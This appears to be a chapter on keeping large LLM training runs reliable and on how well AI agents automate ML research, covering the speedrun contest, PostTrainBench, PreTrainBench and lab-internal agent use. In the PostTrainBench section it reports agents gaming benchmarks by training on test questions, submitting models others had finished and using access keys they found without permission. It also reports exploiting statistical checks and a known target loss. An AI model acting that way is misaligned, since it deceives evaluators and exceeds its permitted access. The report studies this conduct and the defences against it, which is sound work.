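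ByteRobust also allows for mistakes in the code changes that engineers keep making during a long run. It saves non-urgent changes for the next failure, when the job has to stop anyway, or applies them after about 24 hours. The job keeps the same machines during the update, so if it then fails, a newly assigned machine can't be the cause. In a test with 16,384 GPUs, such an update took 65 seconds, compared with almost 13 minutes for a full restart.

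To replace broken machines quickly, ByteRobust keeps tested spare machines running. It uses past failure rates to calculate how many spares would be enough 99% of the time, which came to four for a cluster of 1,024 machines. It also saves a checkpoint after every training step, which slows training by less than 1%, while other systems might save one every 100 steps. It stores each machine's backup on a machine outside that machine's group, so the backup survives if ByteRobust removes the whole group.

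### Results on 9,600 GPUs

Over three months, Wan and colleagues counted about 55,000 incidents across 778,135 training jobs. Most of the jobs must have been small. Nearly 40,000 incidents produced a clear error, while about 6,100 did not, including 5,506 hangs and 442 slowdowns. In the remaining 9,582, people stopped a job to change its code or data.

Two large production runs, each on 9,600 GPUs, are a better test. One trained a model with over 70 billion parameters for three months, and the other trained a mixture-of-experts model with over 200 billion for one month. Effective training time reached 97% in the longer run and was somewhat lower in the other, which used more custom code. Recovery times varied greatly with the kind of fault.

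| Fault | ByteRobust, average | ByteRobust, longest | Older stress tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPU memory error | 10 seconds | 10 seconds | 10 minutes |
| Network error | 1 minute | 1 minute | 5 minutes |
| CUDA error (a failure in a GPU program) | 1.5 minutes | 10 minutes | 9 minutes, or no answer |
| Invalid numbers in the results | 71 minutes | 2 hours | 2 hours, or no answer |

The comparison is rough because ByteRobust's times run from locating the fault to restarting the job, while the last column covers only the testing.

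In a run of several weeks on more than 10,000 GPUs, the earlier system, MegaScale, restarted training over 100 times and dealt with more than 90% of faults automatically. It usually took less than ten minutes to detect and test for a fault, and up to 15 more to regain the lost progress. Effective training time was above 90%. But when network traffic became abnormal without stopping completely, MegaScale alerted a person to investigate. ByteRobust's main advance was to automate many of these unclear cases.

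Better software may not explain the whole improvement. ByteDance's three-month run and 54 days of Meta's Llama 3 training each used about 21 million GPU-hours, but ByteRobust resolved 155 failures, while Meta had 419 unexpected interruptions. If the two companies count failures the same way, ByteDance also had much more reliable machines.

Silent corruption remained the weak point. Wan and colleagues reported that Nvidia's diagnostic tool found only 70% of such faults. Zheng and colleagues later found that standard tests missed over 60% of defective GPUs, perhaps because better detection had exposed more of the hard-to-detect ones. Their tool, SDCHunter, runs the same data through two copies of the model and checks for any difference in the results. Diagnosis used to take days, but training can now resume within about an hour, before anyone knows which GPU is defective.

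This only works if healthy machines produce exactly the same numbers every time, as they did in Google's PaLM run. ByteDance found that repeatable training changed the time per step by less than 0.01%, so there is now little reason not to use it.

Rules written by experts may not be the best way to automate this work either. *HardwareDx* (2026) compared a learned model with carefully maintained rules for diagnosing broken data-centre machines. On machines with H100 GPUs, the learned model diagnosed 93.9% of cases automatically and cut average repair time by about 18%. Machines break often enough to provide plenty of training examples.

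### Failures every 18 minutes

At 100,000 GPUs, restarting the whole job after each failure wastes too much training time, even if the restart is fast. Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026) report in *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* that Meta expects a failure every 18 minutes at this size. Scaling up the rate from a Meta job on 32,000 GPUs would give one about every 50 minutes, assuming eight GPUs per server. Failures therefore seem to increase faster than the number of GPUs, so engineers can't simply extrapolate from a smaller cluster.

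Meta's restarts took up to ten minutes at this scale, which leaves eight minutes of training out of every 18, or 44%. Its new system divides the GPUs into 12 groups of 8,192, each training its own copy of the model on different data. When a GPU fails, only its group has to restart. The others pause for about three minutes in total and otherwise carry on. To rejoin, the restarted group copies the current parameters from a healthy one and contributes a gradient of zero for that step, so that all the copies match again. If the repair takes ten minutes, effective training time is

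$$\frac{8 + 7 \times \frac{11}{12}}{18} \approx 80\%$$

because the run has eight minutes at full strength and seven with 11 of the 12 groups. Meta calculated this figure from a short test on 98,000 GPUs in which engineers deliberately shut down one group, so a run of several months might do worse. Google has used a similar approach in production. *Gemini 2.5* (2025) reports several hardware interruptions an hour, each costing tens of seconds. According to *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (2026), the share of useful time was 93%, compared with 97% for the smaller Gemini 1.0 run.

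Meta still needed experts to diagnose silent corruption. In the 32,000-GPU job, invalid numbers and silent corruption caused 37 interruptions. Engineers traced them to seven machines after investigations that took hours to days. In one case, 32 neighbouring parameters out of two trillion had jumped to enormous values, and the engineers worked out which machine had held them.

### Healthy runs that learn the wrong thing

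These systems restore a run that has stopped, slowed down or started to produce wrong calculations, but they don't check whether a healthy run is learning the right thing. ByteRobust would have counted nearly all of SmolLM3's first attempt as effective training time, despite the seed bug that made Hugging Face start again. It also would not have flagged the attention design that apparently hurt the performance of Meta's Behemoth.

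A newer ByteDance tool, OpGuard, can catch some mistakes in the code. *OpGuard* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a bug that experts spent five days on without progress. The tool compares a suspect run with a trusted one and finds the first operation where their numbers differ, which has cut diagnosis from days to minutes. But someone has to supply the trusted run, and if both runs contain the same mistake, as Hugging Face's trials did, the comparison won't reveal it. Attributing failures to recent code, as ByteRobust does, wouldn't have helped with OpenAI's torch.sum bug either, because that bug was in an old public library.

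People also still decide how to improve a run. While Llama 3 was training, Meta's staff added more mathematics and non-English text and reduced the share of data they had found to be poor. At ByteDance, engineers' changes to the code made the two large runs 1.25 and 1.58 times as efficient as at the start. By comparison, raising effective training time from 90% to 97% makes a run only about 1.08 times as productive. ByteRobust can detect a loss spike, but engineers choose whether to skip some data or change a setting, and the software then applies their decision in about a minute.

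## Agents that train small models: the NanoGPT speedrun, PostTrainBench and PreTrainBench

Since 2025, researchers have been testing whether AI agents can make the decisions that ByteRobust leaves to engineers. An agent here is an AI model that writes code, runs it, reads the results and continues without human help. The tests use models that train in minutes or hours, so an agent can make many attempts. The tests differ in how much the agent has to decide. In the NanoGPT speedrun, it starts from a working program and tries to make training faster. In PostTrainBench, it gets a pretrained model and has to write all the training code itself. In PreTrainBench, it has to build a model from scratch.

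### The NanoGPT speedrun

The speedrun is a public contest that grew out of Andrej Karpathy's code for reproducing GPT-2. Contestants use eight H100 GPUs to train a model with 124 million parameters until its loss on unseen web text falls to 3.28, and the fastest program wins. They can change almost anything except the data. In an April note, METR (2026), which evaluates AI models, counted 77 records by 36 contributors in under two years. These records cut the training time from 45 minutes to 86 seconds, a 31-fold speedup.

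METR also sorted the records by where the ideas came from. Ideas taken directly from papers or software libraries made training 6.7 times as fast, adapted ideas made it another 3.0 times as fast, and ideas invented in the contest another 1.6 times. Only one of the first 20 records introduced an invented idea (the optimizer Muon, which Moonshot later used for Kimi K2), compared with a third of the later records. The contestants first caught up with published research and then had to invent more of their own.

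Because the contest records every step, it makes a good test of whether software can follow written instructions. Zhao, Magka and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark*, gave agents the code for one record and had them try to match the next, for 19 pairs of records. In some trials the agents also got a hint, which could be pseudocode, a plain description or a short paper about the change. The score is the share of the human speedup that the agent recovers:

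$$\text{share recovered} = \frac{t_{\text{old}} - t_{\text{agent}}}{t_{\text{old}} - t_{\text{new}}}$$

Here t_old and t_new are the training times of the two human records, and t_agent is the agent's. If people cut the time from 200 seconds to 180 and the agent reaches 190, it recovers half of the speedup.

Without hints, the agents recovered less than 20% of the speedup on average, and they struggled even with detailed hints. The agents used models such as DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so the scores are long out of date. But the result resembles Collins's finding about the TEA laser, because a correct description of the change was often not enough for the agents to make it work.

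### Karpathy's autoresearch

By March 2026 agents were doing much better. Karpathy let one run for two days on the training code of a small language model. Kahn (2026) reports in *‘The Karpathy Loop’* that the agent completed 700 experiments and found 20 changes that sped up training. When Karpathy applied all 20 to a somewhat larger model, it trained 11% faster.

In this setup, called autoresearch, the agent can edit one file to improve one number, and each experiment has a fixed time limit. Only about 3% of the experiments led to an improvement. That rate would discourage a person, but it hardly matters when each failure takes a few minutes.

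Some critics pointed out that companies had used automated searches for better model designs, known as AutoML, for years. Karpathy replied that those methods were far weaker because they couldn't write arbitrary code or learn from earlier experiments. Tobias Lütke, the chief executive of Shopify, tried autoresearch on one of the company's models and reported a 19% gain after 37 experiments overnight. If that gain was real, some of the skill of tuning a small model is already available to people who don't train models for a living.

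Karpathy expects every frontier lab to do this on a larger scale, with many agents tuning small models and passing the most promising ideas up to bigger ones. This is much like the ladder of trial models at Microsoft AI. He acknowledged that it would be "a lot more complex at scale". The file in autoresearch had 630 lines, and a frontier lab's training code is orders of magnitude longer.

### What agents added to the human record

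The contest's official history credits four of the 77 records jointly to an AI agent and a person. METR judged all four real improvements but found none especially original. Recent human records were not very different, though, and four cases are too few to show that agents have shallower ideas. Nobody outside the teams that built these agents knows how much the people guided them or how many attempts failed.

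One of the agents, Station, noticed that the compiled code had been silently ignoring a setting, a bug the human contestants had missed for months. Meta's engineers had made the same kind of mistake with OPT-175B's optimizer. An agent that routinely checks for such mistakes would be useful in a large run, even if it never proposed anything new.

In July, METR (2026) tried to compare agents with people in dollars. It gave six agents up to $10,000 each, including the cost of GPUs, and up to five days to improve on the 78th record. From interviews with two leading contestants and an AI model's estimates, it put the human cost of a 1% speedup at about 16 hours of work, or $2,500. It then calculated an "expenditure horizon", the budget H at which an agent and a person achieve the same speedup:

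$$G(H) = \frac{H}{c}$$

G(H) is the agent's speedup in percent after spending H dollars, and c is what it costs for a person to achieve a 1% speedup. The horizon is the budget beyond which people are the better value. It was $3,300 for Claude Opus 4.8 and $2,300 for GPT-5.5. Two older models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, also seemed to make gains, but these disappeared when METR measured them again.

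These horizons depend heavily on the estimate of human cost. If a 1% speedup costs people $1,000, Opus 4.8's horizon falls to $120, and if it costs them $10,000, the horizon rises to $14,400. The speedups are more certain. Opus 4.8 gained about 1.5% and GPT-5.5 about 1%, roughly the gain from one or two human records.

The contest's maintainer would have accepted about 70% of the two agents' ideas, but called them "mostly fiddling with knobs" and thought they would be less useful on other models. The maintainer's favourite was GPT-5.5's overhaul of the code that feeds data to the GPUs, which the agent found by examining timings in its own logs. Some of the rejected ideas only worked because the target loss was known in advance. For instance, one agent froze part of the network once the loss came within about 0.001 of the target.

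METR's interviews with two human contestants also show what their skill involves. One spent about 70 hours on a first record, mostly learning the code and the rules, and estimated spending another 500 hours over the year thinking and chatting about ideas. Both spent most of their working time on ideas that failed. Their intuition improved, but they didn't find improvements any faster because the remaining ideas were harder to find. Each spent only $3,000 to $4,000 on GPUs across all their records, and one said that "the bottleneck was ideas, not compute". For most of the agents, by contrast, experiments made up 70% to 90% of the cost. METR attributes this partly to its own setup, which gave each agent constant access to 32 GPUs, but the agents also seem to have used compute in place of good guesses.

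Even in an open contest, the skill is concentrated. By April 2026, ten of the 38 contributors had produced 90% of the total speedup, although anyone could read everyone else's code. Some of the ten may have contributed more because they had more free time.

### Which changes win

Prime Intellect, a company that builds tools for training models, published *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* in August 2026. The paper covers 153 runs by 18 models on a version of the speedrun in which contestants can change only the optimizer and closely related settings. The score is the number of training steps needed to reach the target loss, so faster code doesn't help. Each agent had eight H200 GPUs and no internet access. It was given an ordinary recipe that needed 3,290 steps and was told only that a better one existed. The best human entry needed 2,600 steps.

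Claude Fable 5 reached 2,726 steps after almost nine days, which closed 82% of the gap:

$$\frac{3290 - 2726}{3290 - 2600} \approx 0.82$$

Claude Opus 5 closed 54% and Kimi K3 closed 52%.

This result is far better than METR's 1.5%, but the two tests had very different starting points. Opus 4.8, which took part in both, closed 39% of the gap when it started from Prime Intellect's ordinary recipe, but gained only 1.5% in METR's test, where dozens of people had already improved the program. At least on this task, agents are evidently much better at catching up with existing work than at improving on it.

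Nearly all the models found similar improvements. The successful changes included limits on the size of the weights and of each update, schedules that kept the learning rate high for longer, and averaging the weights near the end of training. The agents differed mainly in how well they ran their experiments.

Much of this came down to handling noise. Two runs of the same recipe end with slightly different losses, because they start from different random numbers. Prime Intellect accepted a record only if the average loss of eight runs was below 3.27859 instead of 3.28, so that an agent would pass by luck only about once in a thousand tries. One in a thousand corresponds to about 3.1 standard deviations, so the typical variation σ of a single run must be roughly

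$$\sigma \approx \frac{\sqrt{8} \times 0.00141}{3.1} \approx 0.0013$$

When an agent runs each of two recipes once, the difference between the results varies √2 times as much as a single result does, or by about 0.0018, so a real gain of 0.001 can easily look like a loss. The weaker models often rejected a whole group of ideas after one such test. They also blamed ideas for failures caused by their own bugs, and Grok 4.5 twice discarded a useful method for this reason.

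The stronger models repeated borderline tests three times and did eight runs only when the result seemed worth the compute. In 42 of about 100 runs, the agent discovered something that Prime Intellect had deliberately left out of the instructions. Repeating a run with the same random numbers still gives a slightly different loss, but the loss varies much less than with different random numbers. Comparing two recipes on the same numbers therefore reveals smaller differences with the same amount of compute.

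After each improvement, the best agents also retested the other parts of the recipe and removed those that no longer helped. When single changes stopped working, Fable 5 began to test pairs of changes that each made results worse alone but helped together. One argument for yolo runs is that testing changes one at a time misses such pairs.

Judgment in training, as people use the term, includes deciding whether a small difference in loss is real and when to return to a failed idea. The better agents now make both kinds of decision on small models. Some of what they did could also be written down as a list for a beginner to follow.

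After 24 hours, two runs of the same model were about 54 steps apart, so the 10-step gap between Opus 5 and Kimi K3 is too small to rank them reliably. Prime Intellect usually started at least three runs per model and continued only the most promising, so the published scores show what a model can do on a good attempt.

### PostTrainBench

In the speedrun, people have already written the program and chosen the data. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) leaves much more to the agent, which must find the data, choose the method and write the code. The agent gets a pretrained model with 1.7 to 4 billion parameters, one H100 GPU, internet access and ten hours to raise the model's score on one benchmark. There are four base models and seven benchmarks, which gives 28 combinations.

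To get one overall score, they give each benchmark i the weight

$$w_i = \frac{1}{s_i^{\text{official}} - s_i^{\text{base}}}$$

and scale the weights so that they add up to one. The two scores s are those of the developers' own finished models and of the untrained base models. A benchmark on which official post-training gains little therefore counts for more per point. One point on AIME, a hard mathematics test, counts about three times as much as one on BFCL, which tests whether a model can call software functions correctly.

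In the results from early 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest among the agents, at 23.2%. The base models scored 7.5% and the official ones 51.1%, so the agent closed about 36% of the gap. Progress had been quick, since Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, scored only 9.9%.

But Rank and colleagues also put a few worked examples in the base models' prompts, without any training, and this raised the models' score to 18.1%. On four of the seven benchmarks, the untrained models with examples did at least as well as the ones Opus 4.6 had trained. Base models often fail such tests because they don't answer in the required format, and much of what the agents taught them may have been that format. The big exception was function calling, where the models Opus 4.6 trained averaged 75.9%, compared with 1.7% for the base models with examples.

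Function calling was also where agents beat the professionals. GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained Google's 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model to a score of 89%, while Google's own finished version scored 67%. An agent also trained SmolLM3 to 91%, compared with 84% for Hugging Face's official release. The agents had to improve only one score, while Google and Hugging Face had to make their models good at many things. The 89% was also unusually high, as GPT-5.1 Codex Max averaged only 30.8% on function calling across all four base models and repeated attempts.

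In one logged run, Claude Opus 4.5 made an inexperienced engineer's mistake while training Gemma 3 to write code. It began with about 203,000 examples, and after five hours and 43 minutes the job was only 38% done. The job needed another nine hours, far more than the time limit allowed, and it timed out. A person with some practice would have checked the speed after a few minutes and seen that the job could not finish in time. Without any help, the agent then cut the data to 20,000 examples, finished a training run, fixed a missing file and tried once more with 30,000. It raised the score from 0 to 37%, for less than $5 in model fees.

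Some agents cheated by training on the test questions, submitting a model that someone else had already finished, or using access keys they had found to generate training data without permission. Rank and colleagues used another AI model to detect training on test data and substituted models, and gave any attempt it caught the base model's score. Prime Intellect had also tightened its rules after agents in earlier trials exploited the statistical test. Anyone using such an agent in a real project would have to check for the same kinds of cheating, because a model trained on the test questions can score well and still perform poorly in use.

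The software around a model also affects its score. GPT-5.1 Codex Max scored about 20% in OpenAI's own coding program and 7.7% in an open-source one called OpenCode. AutoTrainess, a system that gives agents structured tools for training, raised DeepSeek V4-Flash's score in OpenCode from 12.1% to 19.6%. If tools can add that much, part of the skill doesn't need to be in the agent, and developers can write it down once for all agents to use. OpenAI's engineers did something similar for people when they built their experience with GPT-4 into the company's code.

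### PreTrainBench and training from scratch

PreTrainBench, from December 2026, leaves the most decisions to the agent. The agent gets 16 H100s for 24 hours and open internet access, and the model it produces is scored on 22 benchmarks. Gemini 4 Neon scored 35.6 and GPT-6.2 Astra 34.7, while some models built by people scored higher than both and others lower. Success on one of these tests evidently doesn't guarantee success on another, since Claude Fable 5.2 did poorly on PreTrainBench even though the earlier Fable 5 had been well ahead of every other model in Prime Intellect's study.

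An agent that pretrains a model has to divide limited compute between the size of the model and the amount of training text. With the same compute, a model twice as large can be trained on only half as much text. The amount of training also depends on how efficient the agent's code is. If its program runs the GPUs at 40% of their peak speed instead of 30%, it gets a third more training in the same 24 hours. *Singularity-Bench*, a set of six tests from November 2026, includes a similar task with four of Nvidia's newer GB300 GPUs and 12 hours. It notes that an agent with faster code can train a larger model and get better results.

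Another *Singularity-Bench* task is closer to a hard decision in a real lab. The agent continues pretraining a billion-parameter model, which then goes through a fixed stage of reinforcement learning. The agent aims to maximize the gain from that later stage, so it can't simply improve whatever it can measure right away. Frontier labs face the same difficulty in pretraining, because they care about the finished assistant.

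PreTrainBench's 384 GPU-hours would cost about $1,000 at the rental prices that Rank and colleagues quote. One person's work, described in *Training a 3.8B LLM to 0.384 CORE for $998* (Vergnes, 2026), gives a rough idea of what people can do with a similar budget. Vergnes reports training a 3.8-billion-parameter model on 65 billion tokens, using eight newer B200 GPUs for 43 hours. The model scored 0.384 on CORE, a collection of basic language tests on which GPT-2 scores 0.257. An existing public recipe, nanochat, gets 0.310 for about the same money.

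Vergnes was inspired by Karpathy's nanochat code and wanted to learn "the parts you can only learn by starting from scratch". Vergnes worked on the project in the evenings and debugged it on a single consumer GPU first, so the $998 doesn't include the time spent learning. An agent in PreTrainBench has to prepare and complete the final run in the same 24 hours. It recalls the published literature much better than Vergnes, but doesn't get weeks of practice.

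### Finding a recipe and inventing one

Elie Bakouch, who led Prime Intellect's study, has objected that tests like PreTrainBench may reward searching over inventing, because an agent with open internet access could do well by finding a good recipe.

Bakouch's experiments suggest that access to other people's work does make a large difference. *The era of (auto) research* (Bakouch, 2026), a talk given in July, described an earlier attempt at the optimizer speedrun in which agents could look up the latest human records. Opus 4.8 got down to 2,930 steps and GPT-5.5 to 2,950, when the best human result was 2,990. In the later study, without internet access, Opus 4.8 reached 3,018 and GPT-5.5 only 3,234. GPT-5.5 seems to have depended heavily on what others had found, although the comparison isn't exact, because the rules for accepting a record had changed and GPT-5.5's best run in the later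 study lasted only about a day.

Neither experiment produced a fundamentally new method. Agents with access to papers combined ideas from several of them and made small additions. In the later study, Prime Intellect found that cutting off internet access made the models slightly more creative, but their best ideas still resembled published ones. *Can AI automate AI R&amp;D yet?* (Owen, 2026) answers no, based on early results from a different test. Bakouch and Prime Intellect aren't sure whether the lack of new ideas is a real limit of the models or a result of the contest, which rewards many small gains.

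Even without internet access, an agent may be reusing published ideas rather than inventing new ones, because the model may have been trained on the relevant papers. METR found signs of this when it started agents from an old speedrun record after later records had been made public.

Bakouch's objection matters less to the question of how many people can train a leading model than to measuring research ability. Most of what a newcomer has to do is find a recipe, recognise that it is better than the alternatives and get it to work on different hardware. People sometimes fail at this, as Marin did when it left out Ai2's QK-norm. An agent that reliably found and used the right public recipe would save a newcomer from many such mistakes.

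The objection does matter for a lab that wants to lead, because an agent can't look up an unpublished recipe, such as Magic's, or a method that doesn't exist yet. Tests with internet access are therefore probably better evidence of how easily others can catch up than of how fast the leaders will move.

### How far these tests are from a frontier run

The table compares the tests with DeepSeek-V3, which was inexpensive to train by 2024 standards. The costs are based on $3 per GPU-hour for the tests and DeepSeek's own figure of $2 for V3.

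| | GPUs | Time | GPU-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One speedrun attempt | 8 | under 2 minutes | 0.3 | under $1 |
| PostTrainBench, one model and one benchmark | 1 | 10 hours | 10 | $30 |
| PreTrainBench | 16 | 24 hours | 384 | about $1,150 |
| DeepSeek-V3, all training | 2,048 | about two months | 2.8 million | $5.6 million |

The gap to current models is even larger when measured in operations. If an agent in PreTrainBench kept its GPUs at 40% of their peak speed for the full 24 hours, it would perform about 5.5 × 10²⁰ operations. Training DeepSeek V4-Pro took about 18,000 times as many. Magic used four runs to fit the scaling law for its recipe, and even the smallest took on the order of 10²¹ operations, more than the agent would perform in its 24 hours.

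At this size, an agent also doesn't encounter many of the problems that experienced engineers know how to handle. If GPUs failed as often as they did during Llama 3's training, a run on 16 GPUs would be interrupted about once every 130 days, so a 24-hour run would almost always finish uninterrupted. Loss spikes are also rarer in small models, as Google found with PaLM, so an agent could win PreTrainBench without ever having to decide which earlier checkpoint to restart from.

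Mistakes are far more expensive in a large run. In PostTrainBench, Opus 4.5 lost 57% of its time to a job that couldn't finish, which cost less than $20 in GPU time. The same share of V3's training budget would be about $3.2 million. Autoresearch made hundreds of cheap mistakes while finding its 20 improvements, and a lab can't let an agent learn that way when each mistake could cost millions of dollars.

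The speed of feedback may be the most important difference. An agent could do about 65,000 two-minute speedruns in a row in the 90 days it took to train GPT-4. METR notes that developers may not know how well a new pretraining method works on a frontier model until they spend millions of dollars on compute. It expects feedback to stay cheap for some other work, such as post-training and making finished models run faster, and agents should improve there first.

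Small trials can stand in for large ones, but they can also mislead. Ai2's comparison of learning rates for OLMo 2 showed that the ranking of settings can reverse as training continues. A speedrun ends long before such a reversal would appear, so an agent could win with a setting that would do badly in a longer run.

Nobody is likely to run a public test at full scale. Ten training runs the size of DeepSeek-V3's would cost $56 million, and a useful comparison of several agents would need many more than ten. Evidence about agents in large runs will therefore come mostly from labs that already use agents in their own research.

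## OpenAI's research agents in 2026: automation inside a leading lab

On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that it had built an "automated research intern", a goal it had set the previous autumn. OpenAI uses the term for a system that people can direct to do well-specified research tasks, including ones that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

The definition doesn't specify how often the system has to succeed, so an intern that occasionally finishes a task of several days would presumably qualify. In October, agents working without help still completed only about a third of the tasks that take a person four to eight hours.

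OpenAI had made a similar claim in February, when it said the team behind its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex had used early versions of the model to debug its training. That was an anecdote about one team, while the September figures cover the whole research organization.

### Agent-workdays, spending and experiments

OpenAI added up its agents' running time, counting every eight hours as one agent-workday. In mid-August, the research organization used 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. Before June, the agents' total had been lower than the humans'. An agent running nonstop logs three workdays every 24 hours, so 3.1 is roughly equivalent to one agent per person running day and night.

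OpenAI also ranked its researchers by how much they used agents. The median researcher used more than $600 worth a day, and the researcher at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000 worth. These figures are based on the prices OpenAI charges customers, so its own costs are probably lower. "Researcher" means anyone in the research organization, including people who build infrastructure or manage projects.

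Use then grew quickly. By October, median use was $2,400 a day, and agents ran for an average of 5.7 workdays per researcher per day, according to a follow-up that OpenAI published on 18 November, reported in The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that the heaviest users reached $23,000 a day. At $2,400 a day, 250 working days would cost $600,000, well above the roughly $350,000 that Epoch AI gives as a junior researcher's yearly pay at OpenAI.

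OpenAI also tracked the number of experiments per active experimenter. It rose during 2026 and in August reached its highest level since tracking began in January 2025. But OpenAI noted that its compute had also grown significantly, so researchers could probably have run more experiments even without agents.

### Why agent hours are not research output

An agent that watches a training run all night may log a full workday, although a person could check the curves in a few minutes. Agents also log hours when they write code that nobody uses or when several of them try the same fix. Researchers don't personally pay for the agents, so they have little reason to stop one that probably won't find anything.

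Activity can grow much faster than output. In a post on the forum LessWrong, *Grendel1209's Shortform*, Grendel1209 (2026) compared OpenAI's charts and found that in the November figures, token use was about ten times its July level, while the number of experiments per researcher had almost levelled off.

This doesn't prove the tokens were wasted. If researchers are short of GPUs, agents can't increase the number of experiments much, but they can still catch bugs before they ruin an experiment or help researchers choose better experiments. Counting experiments would miss both benefits. It would be more useful to know how much the agents improved the compute efficiency of OpenAI's recipe, which is how Meta measured the work of its new lab.

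OpenAI also asked 101 people how much of their team they would give up for three months of access to frontier agents. The median answer was 40%. If that trade would leave a team's output unchanged, six people with agents do the work of ten without, or about 1.7 each. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports a much higher estimate from a March 2026 poll of 130 research employees. The median respondent reported producing about four times as much with the model Mythos Preview as without any AI, though Anthropic expected the real gain to be somewhat lower. Both figures are opinions, and the difference between them is a good reason not to rely heavily on either.

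### Troubleshooting, monitoring and deciding

To find out what its agents were doing, OpenAI sorted their output using a scheme from Epoch AI. The scheme divides AI research into six kinds of work:

- deciding what to work on
- designing ideas and specifications
- building code and datasets
- running training jobs, evaluations and hardware
- analysing the results
- communicating them to others

In January, code for research and infrastructure was the largest category of the agents' output. By August, the agents were doing more of every kind of work, notably technical help and run monitoring. High-level planning was still a very small share of their output.

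OpenAI measured these shares in tokens, which understates the importance of decisions. A new data pipeline may take tens of thousands of tokens to write, while an instruction to stop a run and lower the learning rate takes about a dozen. OpenAI separately states that people still set the research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system.

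The growth in technical help is especially relevant to tacit knowledge. Several OpenAI teams used to hold office hours, where researchers could get help with broken experiments. Attendance fell in 2026, and one team stopped holding them. Researchers also posted fewer questions in one of the main internal technical support channels, and as far as OpenAI knows, they didn't take those questions to another channel run by people.

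Many such questions are about things a colleague knows but nobody has written down, such as which setting makes two internal programs work together. The British laboratories that Collins studied got the same kind of help by telephoning someone with a working laser. An agent can probably answer many of these questions by reading the code and logs and trying things out. If so, much of this knowledge was never hard to put into words, and people asked a colleague because that was faster than investigating.

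Monitoring a run seems to need more judgment. The GPT-4.5 team found that about half of the things that looked really bad were fine. Udinmwen reports that agents succeeded at 79% of training-run checks. But a check can be as simple as confirming that the loss is still falling, so the figure doesn't show that agents can recognise an unhealthy run as well as an experienced engineer.

Agents also failed at 75% of complex coding tasks on inference software, which runs finished models. This is a little surprising, because METR had expected early progress in making finished models run faster, where feedback is easy to get. Such feedback may not help much if an agent has to understand a large, complicated system before it can change anything.

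### Success rates and uncertain cases

In September, OpenAI reported that agents had become more successful at tasks of most lengths between January and July. Task length was the estimated time a person would need, and an AI classifier judged whether each task had succeeded. People had stepped in at least once during more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks over the previous six months. Stepping in could mean anything from correcting a file name to rescuing the whole task.

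The November figures count only tasks that agents finished without anyone stepping in. Between March and October, their success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. But The Rundown AI notes that the mix of tasks also changed. Researchers may have learned which tasks to keep for themselves, which would raise the success rate even if the agents hadn't improved.

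OpenAI's September charts leave out every task whose outcome was uncertain. Suppose s tasks clearly succeed, f clearly fail and u are uncertain. The chart shows s/(s + f), while the true rate could be anywhere in the range

$$\frac{s}{s+f+u} \;\le\; \text{true rate} \;\le\; \frac{s+u}{s+f+u}$$

For instance, if 40 tasks succeed, 20 fail and 40 are uncertain, the chart shows 67%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 40% to 80%.

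The uncertain cases probably also include some of the work that is hardest to judge. It is much easier to tell whether an agent fixed a crash than whether it was right to abandon an idea after two disappointing trials. The charts are therefore better evidence about tasks with clear answers than about research judgment. OpenAI also dropped any data point based on fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users, which probably removed some of the longest tasks.

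An outside test was less favourable. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's work, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee. Epoch AI doesn't train frontier models, so its tasks differ from OpenAI's, but it had no model to promote.

### What Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Moonshot have disclosed

Anthropic has released figures about as detailed as OpenAI's. By May 2026, Claude had written more than 80% of the code the company merged into its codebase. Claude's success rate on the most open-ended coding tasks was 76%, up 50 percentage points in six months. This figure and OpenAI's 35% can't show which company has better agents, because Anthropic sorted its tasks by how open-ended they were, not by how long they would take a person, and used Claude as the judge.

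In one of Anthropic's examples, a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, and an engineer gave Claude access to the cluster and little other information. Claude tested one setting at a time on the running jobs until it found an obscure debugging flag that caused the crashes, then reproduced the problem and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours, while Anthropic would normally expect it to take two or three days.

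OpenAI's torch.sum bug was harder to find because its symptoms were rarer and seemed unrelated. But an agent can read a lot of code quickly, so it might have noticed the unusual code path sooner than the engineer did, if someone had decided the rare crashes were worth investigating.

In September, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* set out a broader measure of how much of the work AI does. According to The Rundown AI, Claude "led" 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. Leading means completing most of a task from a broad prompt while a person supervises. Anthropic weights each task by the time people would spend on it, and relies partly on Claude's own ratings.

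*Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff from mid-August to late October. According to a summary by Globaia, AI helps Anthropic's researchers a great deal but can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely by itself. Researchers did, however, describe "signs of life".

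The public can't check much of METR's reasoning. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. So Anthropic apparently regards some of what it has learned about AI-assisted research as a trade secret.

Google DeepMind has disclosed much less. Koray Kavukcuoglu has said that AI systems help build their successors, but he didn't say how much. Google's most concrete figures date from May 2025, when it announced that its agent AlphaEvolve had made one kernel in Gemini's training 23% faster and cut the total training time by 1%. The overall saving was small because the kernel had taken up only about 5% of the training time, if 23% faster means 1.23 times the speed.

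The example from China, Kimi K3's work on Moonshot AI's kernels, is similar to Google's. Kernel work has a clear test, which is whether the new program gives the right answer and runs faster. Neither example involved deciding what the model should learn or whether to continue a run.

### Which skills have moved to agents

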